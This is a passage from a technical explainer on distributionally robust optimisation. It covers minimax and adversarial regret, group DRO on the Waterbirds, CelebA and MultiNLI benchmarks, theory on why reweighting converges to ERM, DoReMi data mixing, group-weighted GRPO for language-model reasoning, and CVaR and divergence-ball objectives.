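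| Method | Worst shortfall, original labels (points) | Worst shortfall, noisy labels (points) | Average accuracy, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 10.00 | 28.89 | 73.22% |
| Minimax regret | 10.00 | 10.00 | 73.89% |
| Adversarial functions | 13.33 | 10.00 | 71.30% |

DRO's largest shortfall with noisy labels was on blond men, whose labels were clean. Its shortfalls on the dark-haired groups were under four points. This is the pattern the two-source example predicts. DRO and minimax regret had nearly the same average accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the shortfall on blond men.

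On the original labels, the new method did worse than the other two, with an average accuracy of 89.33% against more than 92% for both of them. It was faster than minimax regret, taking 7.5 hours instead of about 12.5, of which 7.5 went to training separate models for the four groups. The saving should grow with the number of groups. The evidence that the new method preserves accuracy in neural networks comes from one dataset with artificial noise.

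### When the size of the ambiguity set is unknown

All of these methods take the ambiguity set as given. In the speech-recognition example, however, the choice between models A and B depended on whether the designer capped the share of street recordings at 15% or 20%, and a designer may have no grounds for either figure. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, apply the idea of regret to this problem. They consider a family of sets $\mathcal U_\gamma$ that grow with a radius $\gamma$, and define the adversarial regret

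$$A(\theta,\gamma) = \sup_{Q\in\,\mathcal U_\gamma} R_Q(\theta) \;-\; \min_{\theta'} \sup_{Q\in\,\mathcal U_\gamma} R_Q(\theta').$$

$A(\theta,\gamma)$ is the gap between a model's worst-case risk and the worst-case risk achievable by a designer who knew the right radius $\gamma$. Ordinary regret sets a harder standard, because it compares the model with someone who knows the exact test distribution. The method finds the model with the smallest $\alpha$ for which $A(\theta,\gamma)\le\alpha\,\phi(\gamma)$ at every radius. The designer chooses the rate function $\phi$, which sets how much the gap may grow with the radius. A constant $\phi$ bounds the gap in absolute terms. Setting $\phi$ equal to the informed designer's worst-case risk bounds the gap as a percentage of that risk.

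Suppose the cap for the two speech models can be anything from 10% to 100%. Model B is at most 0.02 worse than the right choice, when the cap is 10%, while model A can be 0.25 worse, when the cap is 100%. With a constant rate function, the method therefore selects B without needing a specified cap. Checking the two extreme caps is enough here because each model's worst-case risk is linear in the cap. Kurtz and van Parys prove that this simplification holds in general for such problems when the rate function is concave.

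Their paper also contains a warning about ordinary minimax regret. A planner must place a hub for customers whose locations follow an uncertain distribution, and the loss is the squared distance from hub to customer. If the planner trusts the predicted distribution completely, the best location is that distribution's mean. The customers' spread cancels out of the regret, just as $n$ did for the laboratories, leaving the squared distance from the hub to the true mean. In the paper's example, minimising worst-case regret to guard against a wrong prediction gave a higher worst-case loss than trusting the prediction completely, at every radius, including zero.

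In the laboratory example, the subtraction removes a poor instrument's measurement error, which harms nobody. Here it removes the spread of the customers, but those who live far from the hub really do have to travel, so a cautious planner needs to count that spread as part of the cost. The hub that minimises adversarial regret stayed within about 0.046 of the informed planner's worst-case cost at every radius.

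Kurtz and van Parys do not guarantee that $\alpha$ is small. If customers can be anywhere on an endless road and the prediction puts them all at its start, the gap for any fixed hub grows without limit as the radius increases. The rate function then has to grow too, for example as $(1+\gamma)^q$, and the designer has to choose $q$. This replaces a guess about the size of the shift with a decision about how much performance may decline as the shift grows, which is often easier to make.

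They tested the method in simulations of a purchasing problem with 50 items, uncertain prices and a required total weight. For normally distributed prices, exponents of 0.5 and above gave a better trade-off between average and worst-case cost on new data than ordinary robust optimisation or minimax regret did. A competing method that works from a target cost came close, but its results were sensitive to the target. Ordinary robust optimisation gave its best trade-offs with uncertainty sets so small that they contained none of the training or test prices, so its guarantee covered none of the cases on which the solutions were tested.

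## Known groups: bird photographs and language-model prompts

Group DRO needs a list of groups instead of a radius. Its standard test case for neural networks is Waterbirds, a set of edited bird photographs.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from an existing collection of bird photographs. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest.

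Bird type and background together define four groups. The training set has 4,795 images, of which nearly 3,500 show landbirds on land and more than 1,050 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land.

A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right. The 56 waterbirds on land have only 1.2% of the weight in the average loss that ERM minimises. A network can therefore greatly reduce its loss before learning anything about beaks or feet. The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the training data but may not elsewhere.

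The accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues measured fit this account. After a single pass through the training data, a network trained with ERM had a test accuracy of 93.8% on average but only 6.7% on the worst group. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the worst group. With further training, the network classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on the worst test group rose only to 60.0%, probably because it had memorised many of the exceptions.

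Two other datasets have the same structure. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, and its rarest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" and "nothing" to produce a contradiction, so a model can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. The rarest of the six groups is implied sentences that contain a negation, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples.

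### The training loop

If group $g$ has $n_g$ training examples, group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat R_g(\theta), \qquad \hat R_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
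2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, with its loss multiplied by $q_g$.

The second step is the adversary's move and the third is the learner's. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights of 0.25, the step size is 0.5, and the losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.8 for landbirds on water, 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for waterbirds on water. After one update of every group, waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.42 and landbirds on land a weight of 0.16. Because the group of waterbirds on land is so small, each of its images now counts about 160 times as much as an image of a landbird on land.

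If the losses stayed the same, the weight on waterbirds on land would reach 0.61 after the second update and 0.77 after the third. But the gradient steps normally lower the loss of the heavily weighted group, and its weight stops growing once other groups have losses as high.

An earlier algorithm for group DRO selected the group with the highest average loss at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual version adds less than 5% to the training time. They prove that its worst-group risk approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, but the proof assumes convex losses and so does not cover neural networks.

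### Results on three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the photographs and BERT, an early language model, on the sentence pairs. The table below gives test accuracies in per cent. Standard training uses the usual mild regularisation and continues until the network fits the data. Early stopping ends training after one pass through the photographs or three through the sentence pairs.

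| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO with early stopping, worst group | Group DRO with early stopping, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO made almost no difference under standard training. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points, although both networks had fitted every training image. The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly and does not explain this gain.

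With early stopping, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 12 to 47 points higher than standard ERM's, and its average accuracy was 1 to 4 points lower. Early stopping alone does not help. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM at the same point, its worst-group accuracy was 6.7% on Waterbirds, 25.0% on CelebA and 66.0% on MultiNLI.

A much stronger penalty on the size of the network's parameters had a similar effect on the two photograph datasets. With a penalty 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, while ERM fell to 21.3% and 37.8%. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

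Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and test than large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum. With $C=2$, the term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the small group even when its training loss is already low. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$, the correction was too strong and performance on the large groups fell.

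Sagawa and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training networks on equal numbers of examples from every group, which amounts to using fixed weights. With all methods tuned, it achieved most of group DRO's gain on the photographs, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. But on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. A worst-case solution is generally a stationary point for some fixed mixture, as in the laboratory example, but that mixture need not have equal shares.

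### Why a perfect fit leaves nothing to change

The average training loss is a weighted sum of the group losses, $\sum_g (n_g/N)\hat R_g(\theta)$, and no loss is negative. Each term is therefore at most the whole sum, which gives

$$\max_g \hat R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{N}{\min_g n_g}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

For Waterbirds, the factor $N/\min_g n_g$ is 4,795/56, or about 86, so when the average training loss is 0.0001, no group's training loss can exceed 0.0086. A network that fits every example therefore nearly minimises both the average and the worst-group loss, whichever it was trained on. The factors $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$ are then all close to 1, so the group weights hardly change, and the gradients are close to zero whatever those weights are.

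A network that fits its training data perfectly has no worst group in training for group DRO to improve. Its errors appear only on new images, which the objective does not include. Regularisation prevents a perfect fit, so the network has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% of its own worst group correctly.

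### Reweighting methods that end where ERM does

Many networks fit the same 4,795 images perfectly, and some may do better than others on new waterbirds in forests. Group DRO could still help if its changing weights led training towards one of the better networks. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that under certain conditions the weights do not have this effect.

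The proof covers any method that gives each training example a weight at every step and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. ERM is the special case in which all the weights are equal. In group DRO, each example's weight is $q_g/n_g$.

The argument is easiest to see for a linear model $f(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ and example weights $q_i$ is

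$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle - y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

Every step adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to the parameters. The weights affect the size of these multiples but can't introduce a new direction. With $n$ linearly independent inputs, the parameters can therefore move in only $n$ dimensions. A perfect fit imposes $n$ equations, and exactly one point in those $n$ dimensions satisfies them all. That point depends only on the starting parameters and the training data.

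For example, suppose three parameters start at zero and there are two training inputs, $(1,0,0)$ with label 2 and $(0,1,0)$ with label −1. No gradient step can change the third parameter, and a perfect fit requires the first two to be 2 and −1. Giving the second example a weight of 0.99 makes the second parameter reach −1 sooner but doesn't change the final values.

Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

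The theorem assumes that the learning rate is small enough and that training continues until the loss reaches zero. It also assumes that every weight settles at a positive value, since an example with zero weight is no longer part of the training set. Group DRO met this last condition in the digit experiment because its weights depend on the running sum of each group's losses. If the losses shrink fast enough for these sums to stay finite, every weight settles at a positive value.

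Zhai and colleagues prove an approximate version for neural networks, again with squared loss. If two very wide, fully connected networks start from the same parameters and one is trained by ERM and the other by reweighting, their final outputs differ by at most order $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width. Making the networks 16 times wider halves this bound.

Classification needs a separate argument, because the logistic loss only approaches zero as the parameters grow without limit. For linear models, the direction of the parameters still converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin between the two classes, for every choice of weights. Zhai and colleagues have no such result for neural network classifiers trained without regularisation, so the theory neither predicts nor rules out the unexplained 17-point gain on Waterbirds.

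### Regularisation and early stopping

Networks don't have to be trained to zero loss, and Sagawa and colleagues got their best results from networks that stopped short of it. Zhai and colleagues accept this but show that if a penalty is too weak to worsen the fit, the weights on the training examples still have little effect. If a regularised network's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of the unregularised ERM network by at most an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ in the wide-network limit.

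They conclude that regularisation must lower training performance significantly. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO with the strong penalty still classified 99.1% of the training images correctly. A network can put nearly every image on the right side of the boundary while its loss stays well above zero, so regularisation can raise the training loss significantly with little effect on training accuracy.

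*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the benefit of early stopping with a simplified network whose training dynamics can be solved exactly. It considers common and rare classes instead of groups. In this model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the strength of its signal in the labels, and a common class with $R$ times as many examples has a signal about $\sqrt R$ times as strong. Ordinary training therefore learns to tell the common classes apart first and the rare ones last. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the network learn these distinctions at roughly the same speed, though it reaches the same end point with or without them.

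They saw the same order in a small image network trained on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could separate the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, all four digits had improved together by step 70. The weights help if training stops at that point, but the benefit later disappears. The groups in Waterbirds do not match the classes, so this result explains group DRO only by analogy.

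The combination also seems to matter for language models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) presents a later reweighting method and tests it by fine-tuning a Llama model with three billion parameters. The paper reports that the method works best with strong regularisation, because otherwise the extra weight on hard groups can lead the network to memorise them.

There are other ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Zhai's doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), lists adding or removing training data and using a loss that approaches zero more slowly than the logistic loss. In the digit experiment, a loss of this kind kept the differently weighted classifiers from converging to the same direction. Another way is to use a model too small to fit all the training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when only the last layer of a network is retrained. This leaves fewer parameters than examples,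 so the weighting still affects the solution at the end of training.

Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general solution. They point to benchmarks from real applications where reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM, even with early stopping. Waterbirds has a single spurious clue, which its designers knew.

### Group labels and validation data

Before training with group labels on Waterbirds, someone has to suspect that the background could mislead the model and record the background of each image. The trained model doesn't need the labels to classify new images.

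The group labels do not have to be perfect. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender and instead supplied whether the person wore lipstick, along with four irrelevant attributes such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

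The designer also needs labelled validation data to choose the penalty and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues made this easier by giving each type of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the validation set. They warned that tuning would be noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses such a skewed split, with 13 waterbirds on land, so one extra mistake lowers the measured accuracy of that group by almost eight percentage points.

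Much later work has tried to reduce these requirements. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the competing methods into those that need group labels for training, those that need them only for validation, and those that need none. Group DRO is in the first and most demanding class.

Group DRO is also still hard to beat. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists its worst-group accuracies as 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, very close to the original tuned results. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls the early-stopped version the most competitive form of the method.

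ERM has not closed the gap on Waterbirds either. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ERM's worst-group accuracy was 64.9%, and 46.4% on a harder version in which every training bird has its usual background. Group DRO cannot be applied as usual to the harder version because two of the four groups have no training examples, and so no loss to maximise.

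Results also depend heavily on the network that supplies the features. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer of several pretrained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84%, while the robust methods averaged between 63% and 95%. Repeated ERM runs in the same setting gave identical results, so ERM's range came entirely from differences between settings. A developer may gain as much from choosing a better pretrained network as from changing the objective.

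Even with perfect labels, group DRO protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups. It treats the 56 images of waterbirds on land as representative of every waterbird that might appear in a forest. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) changed which minority-group images were used for training and which for testing, and report that existing methods then failed.

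Their remedy is to let the adversary move examples within each group as well as reweight the groups. The maximum distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, so it is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. The designer has to choose the overall scale, which reintroduces the radius that group DRO had removed.

### Choosing text for pretraining

Training data for language models also comes in named groups, such as web pages, books and computer code, and developers have to decide how much of each to use. In 2023 Xie and colleagues proposed DoReMi, which makes this choice with group DRO. It first trains a small reference model on a default mixture. It then trains a second small model with group DRO, using each source's excess loss over the reference model. The source weights, averaged over this second run, become the mixture for a much larger model.

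Subtracting the reference loss serves the same purpose as in minimax regret. Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the data for one with 8 billion. The larger model's average accuracy on a set of tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the default mixture, and it matched that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

Later comparisons were less favourable to DoReMi. *RegMix* (2024) trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to their results and matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computation. *Aioli* (2024) compared several methods for choosing mixtures and found that none consistently gave a lower average test loss than drawing equally from every source. DoReMi showed that a worst-group procedure can find a good mixture, but these comparisons give little reason to think optimising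 for the worst group is essential.

### Prompts grouped by success rate

In January 2026, group DRO reached another stage of language-model training. When developers train a model to reason, they often have it write several answers to each maths problem, check the answers automatically and make the correct ones more likely. A common algorithm for this, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. If $r_j$ is the reward of answer $j$, its score, or advantage, is

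$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a prompt with one right answer out of four gives that answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58.

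GRPO normally treats all prompts alike, so much of the training still goes to easy prompts after the model has learned to solve them. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead weighted prompts by group. The groups need no human labels. The training program sorts prompts into ten bins by how often the model has recently solved them, counting a prompt as solved if at least one of eight answers is right. As the model improves, prompts move to higher bins.

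Each bin's weight is the exponential of its smoothed recent loss, and the program multiplies the advantages in the bin by that weight. The Waterbirds loop is similar, except that its weights accumulate all past losses, whereas a bin's weight falls once its recent losses fall.

A second method leaves the advantages unchanged and varies the number of answers per prompt between 2 and 12, with an average of 4. It relies on a calculation of total noise, which is lowest when the number of answers for a bin is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$, where $v_b$ is the variance of the bin's training signal for a single answer. A bin with four times the variance should therefore get twice as many answers.

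Panaganti and colleagues tested each method separately on three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, using about 14,100 maths problems for training. The table gives pass@8 at each run's best checkpoint. Pass@8 is the percentage of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers was right.

| Model size | GRPO | Weighted prompts | Varied number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
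| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

Weighting the prompts brought relative gains of 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0%, or between 4.9 and 7.4 percentage points. These gains are substantial for the same number of sampled answers, though the extra bookkeeping slows training somewhat. The second method did about as well, although it minimises average noise rather than a worst-case loss. Much of the benefit may therefore come from spending less effort on prompts the model already handles well.

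### Whether this is still worst-case training

Panaganti and colleagues found that, early in training, the weights favoured bins with higher success rates than the typical prompt had, and most prompts moved into those bins later. They describe this as a moving frontier at the edge of the model's ability. With the largest model, the pattern eventually reversed slightly, as most prompts became easy and the weights shifted towards the remaining hard ones. If the loss were the model's failure rate, the worst group would instead always be the bin of prompts that the model almost never solves, and a worst-case method would put nearly all the weight there.

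One reason is that the weights follow the GRPO training loss, which is a poor measure of failure. The advantages for a prompt add up to zero, as in the example with one right answer out of four. When the model samples its answers, the average loss on a prompt is therefore only a small penalty for drifting from the original model, whether or not it solved the prompt. Differences between bins come from that penalty and from the updates that follow, and the program also boosts the losses of rare bins.

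A more basic difference from Waterbirds is that a prompt's group depends on how well the model solves it. A waterbird on land stays in its group however well the network classifies it, so a low worst-group loss means the network performs well on those birds. A prompt leaves the bottom bin once the model starts to solve it, so the failure rate in that bin stays above 90% however much the model is trained, unless the bin empties. A worst-case bound over such bins would give no information about the model's performance on any fixed set of problems.

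The method is better described as an adaptive curriculum that sets weights the way group DRO does. Panaganti and colleagues report one direct measurement of worst-group performance, from a small study on the MATH maths benchmark. In the worst group, the model solved 33.9% of problems at the first attempt when trained with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with their method. They leave tests under distribution shift to future work.

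### Prompts the model never solves

Ordinary group DRO gives extra weight to groups with errors that no model can avoid, as it did with the noisy laboratory. GRPO largely prevents this. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Multiplying by the bin's weight still gives zero, so the prompt doesn't affect what the model learns about solving problems, even at the maximum weight of 15.

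The computation spent on the answers is still wasted, and for a weak model the waste can be large. At the end of training, about 45% of the prompts for the smallest model were still in the bottom bin. Some of those were probably solvable with more attempts. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, four answers include a correct one 3.9% of the time and twelve answers 11.4% of the time. Varying the number of answers can therefore help with very hard prompts, but not with impossible ones. Agents trained on mazes with no route to the goal have the same problem.

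A prompt with a wrong answer key is more harmful than an impossible one. Usually none of the model's answers match the key, and the prompt has no effect. When one does match, that wrong answer receives a large positive advantage, which the weight on the prompt's bin can multiply.

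## Reweighting the training data: divergence balls

When nobody can supply the group labels that group DRO needs, the adversary can instead reweight individual examples within a divergence ball. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ and $s_i$ the factor by which the adversary multiplies its weight. A model's worst-case loss is then

$$\max_{s}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \phi(s_i)\le r,\quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i=1,\quad s_i\ge 0.$$

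Here $\phi$ is the convex function that defines the divergence ball, and $r$ is the ball's radius. The problem depends on the examples only through their losses, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting two examples with the same loss differently, even if they come from different groups.

### The worst fraction of cases

The simplest choice of $\phi$ is zero for factors up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite above. The weights can then vary without penalty up to this cap, and the worst-case loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases.

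The worst-case weights follow from an exchange argument. Suppose an example is below the cap while another with a lower loss has some weight. Shifting weight to the example with the higher loss raises the weighted average loss, so the weights were not the worst possible. The adversary therefore takes the examples in order of decreasing loss, giving each the full factor $1/\alpha$ until the weight runs out, and the remaining examples get zero.

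If five examples have losses 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and $\alpha=0.3$, each starts with weight 0.2 and can rise to at most $0.2/0.3=0.667$. The example with loss 4 gets weight 0.667 and the example with loss 2 gets the remaining 0.333, so the CVaR is 3.33.

Training programs normally use an equivalent formula with a threshold $\eta$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

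where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The best threshold is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction, which is 2 in the example. Each training step then updates the model only on examples above the threshold. In a $\chi^2$ ball the weights above the threshold grow in proportion to $\ell-\eta$, and in a Kullback–Leibler ball they grow exponentially with the loss.

CVaR also bounds the risk of groups that nobody has identified. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, restricting the population to that group multiplies each example's weight by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$, so the group's distribution lies in the ambiguity set. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) applies the same idea to the $\chi^2$ ball with a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share. For a 10% group this radius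 is 81, which is larger than necessary. The weighting factors average 1 and never exceed $1/\alpha$, so their mean square is at most $1/\alpha$ and a radius of $1/\alpha-1$, here 9, is enough.

### Small balls penalise the spread of the losses

For the $\chi^2$ ball, write each factor as $s=1+\Delta$. The changes $\Delta$ must average zero, and their mean square can be at most $r$. The worst-case loss is then the ordinary average plus the covariance between $\Delta$ and the loss. That covariance is largest when $\Delta$ is proportional to the loss minus its mean, which gives

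$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\sqrt{r}\;\text{SD}(\ell).$$

This is exact when the ball is small enough that none of the resulting weights is negative. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, review the general result for smooth divergences, where the penalty is $\sqrt{2r/\phi''(1)}$ times the standard deviation, up to an error of order $r$. Statisticians usually call this variance regularisation, although the penalty is on the standard deviation.

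Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has an average of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.6. ERM selects the second model because its average loss is lower. With $r=0.01$, the worst-case losses are 0.32 and 0.34, so DRO selects the first model, whose loss varies less.

The penalty is useful even when no shift occurs. A model's average loss on $n$ examples can understate its true risk by an amount of order $\text{SD}(\ell)/\sqrt n$. A ball with a radius of order $1/n$ adds a margin of that size, though a ball this small protects only against an unlucky sample. In *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023) point out that the DRO objective also has a computational advantage, because it stays convex when the loss is convex, while the average plus the standard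 deviation generally does not.

### Ranking classifiers by their worst-case error

With 0–1 loss, the spread adds no information beyond the error rate. The loss of a classifier with error rate $e$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, which rises with $e$ up to one half, so penalising it doesn't change the ranking of classifiers with error rates below one half. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved a more general result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* For a divergence ball of any size, one classifier has a lower worst-case error than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error is below one.

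The proof uses the fact that the loss takes only two values. Since $\phi$ is convex, the adversary can average its weights within the misclassified examples, and within the correct ones, without leaving the ball or changing the objective. It then only has to choose how much weight to move from correct examples to errors, so the result depends only on the number of errors.

For CVaR over the worst 20% of cases, a classifier with ordinary error $e$ has a worst-case error of $\min(1, e/0.2)$. An ordinary error of 5% becomes 25%, and 8% becomes 40%. Once the ordinary error reaches 20%, the adversary can fill the entire worst fifth with mistakes, so every classifier at or above that level has a worst-case error of 100% and the measure can't distinguish between them.

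Suppose two classifiers are both wrong 5% of the time, but one makes its errors evenly across the population and the other is wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of it. Both have a worst-case error of 25%, although most people would call only the first robust. A designer who chooses a penalty or a stopping point by worst-case error over such a ball will make the same choice as one who uses ordinary error.

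### Surrogate losses

Networks train on a smooth surrogate for the 0–1 loss, such as the logistic loss, because the 0–1 loss gives no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues have two results for surrogate losses.

The stronger result assumes that the designer knows the training distribution exactly, that the model can represent any function, and that $\phi$ is differentiable, which excludes CVaR. The surrogate must also be calibrated, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses are, meaning that minimising it under these ideal conditions gives the classifier with the lowest error. DRO then has a solution that, like ERM's, predicts the most probable label under the training distribution at every input.

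To see why, suppose a robust model predicts "landbird" for images that show waterbirds 70% of the time. That prediction minimises the reweighted loss only if the adversary has given the landbird labels enough extra weight to outweigh the waterbird labels. But the landbird labels have the lower loss, because the model predicts landbird. Moving some weight back to the waterbirds would raise the loss and make the weights more even, so the original weights were not the worst case.

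The other result covers finite data and any differentiable model with a single output. A DRO solution is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that penalises large errors more heavily. For example, the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO still optimises the classifier for the training distribution, but is more sensitive to outliers.

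That conclusion is strongest for flexible models with plenty of data. A linear classifier often cannot predict the most probable label for every input, so a steeper loss can lead to a different boundary, perhaps one that serves a minority better. In regression, the same loss usually applies in training and in use, so the theorem gives no reason to expect DRO to fail, although outliers are still a problem.

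### Restricting the adversary

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to an adversary that can set every weight separately. Their remedy is to sort the examples into categories, such as classes or places of collection, and to let the adversary change only the proportions of the categories. This brings back the groups of group DRO, but with a limit on how far their proportions can move. For a small $\chi^2$ ball, the objective is

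$$R(\theta)+\sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\big(R_g(\theta)-R(\theta)\big)^2},$$

where $p_g$ is the share of category $g$ and $R_g$ its risk. The penalty now applies to the spread between categories. With $r=0.04$ and the 5% group as a category, the classifier with evenly distributed errors keeps its 5% worst-case error, while the one that fails the whole group rises to 9.4%.

They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5. The table gives errors in per cent for some of the tasks; "shifted" means the worst-case error over category proportions. The categories are the classes, except in the last row, where they are individual letters merged into two classes.

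| Task | ERM, ordinary | Example-level DRO, ordinary | Category-level DRO, ordinary | ERM, shifted | Example-level DRO, shifted | Category-level DRO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Letter, sub-categories | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |

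Example-level DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons the paper reports. By the theorem on 0–1 loss, its worst-case error over its own ball was therefore no lower than ERM's. Category-level DRO had a lower shifted error than ERM in eleven of the twelve, but the trade-off was sometimes poor. On the sub-category letter task, it lowered the worst-case error by nine points but nearly doubled the ordinary error.

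### Groups that shrink when a model serves them badly

Hashimoto and colleagues give the best case for reweighting without group labels. They model the feedback loop in which a service, like the voice assistant mentioned earlier, loses the users it serves badly and then retrains without their data. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ expected users and the current model has risk $R_k$ on them, the next round has

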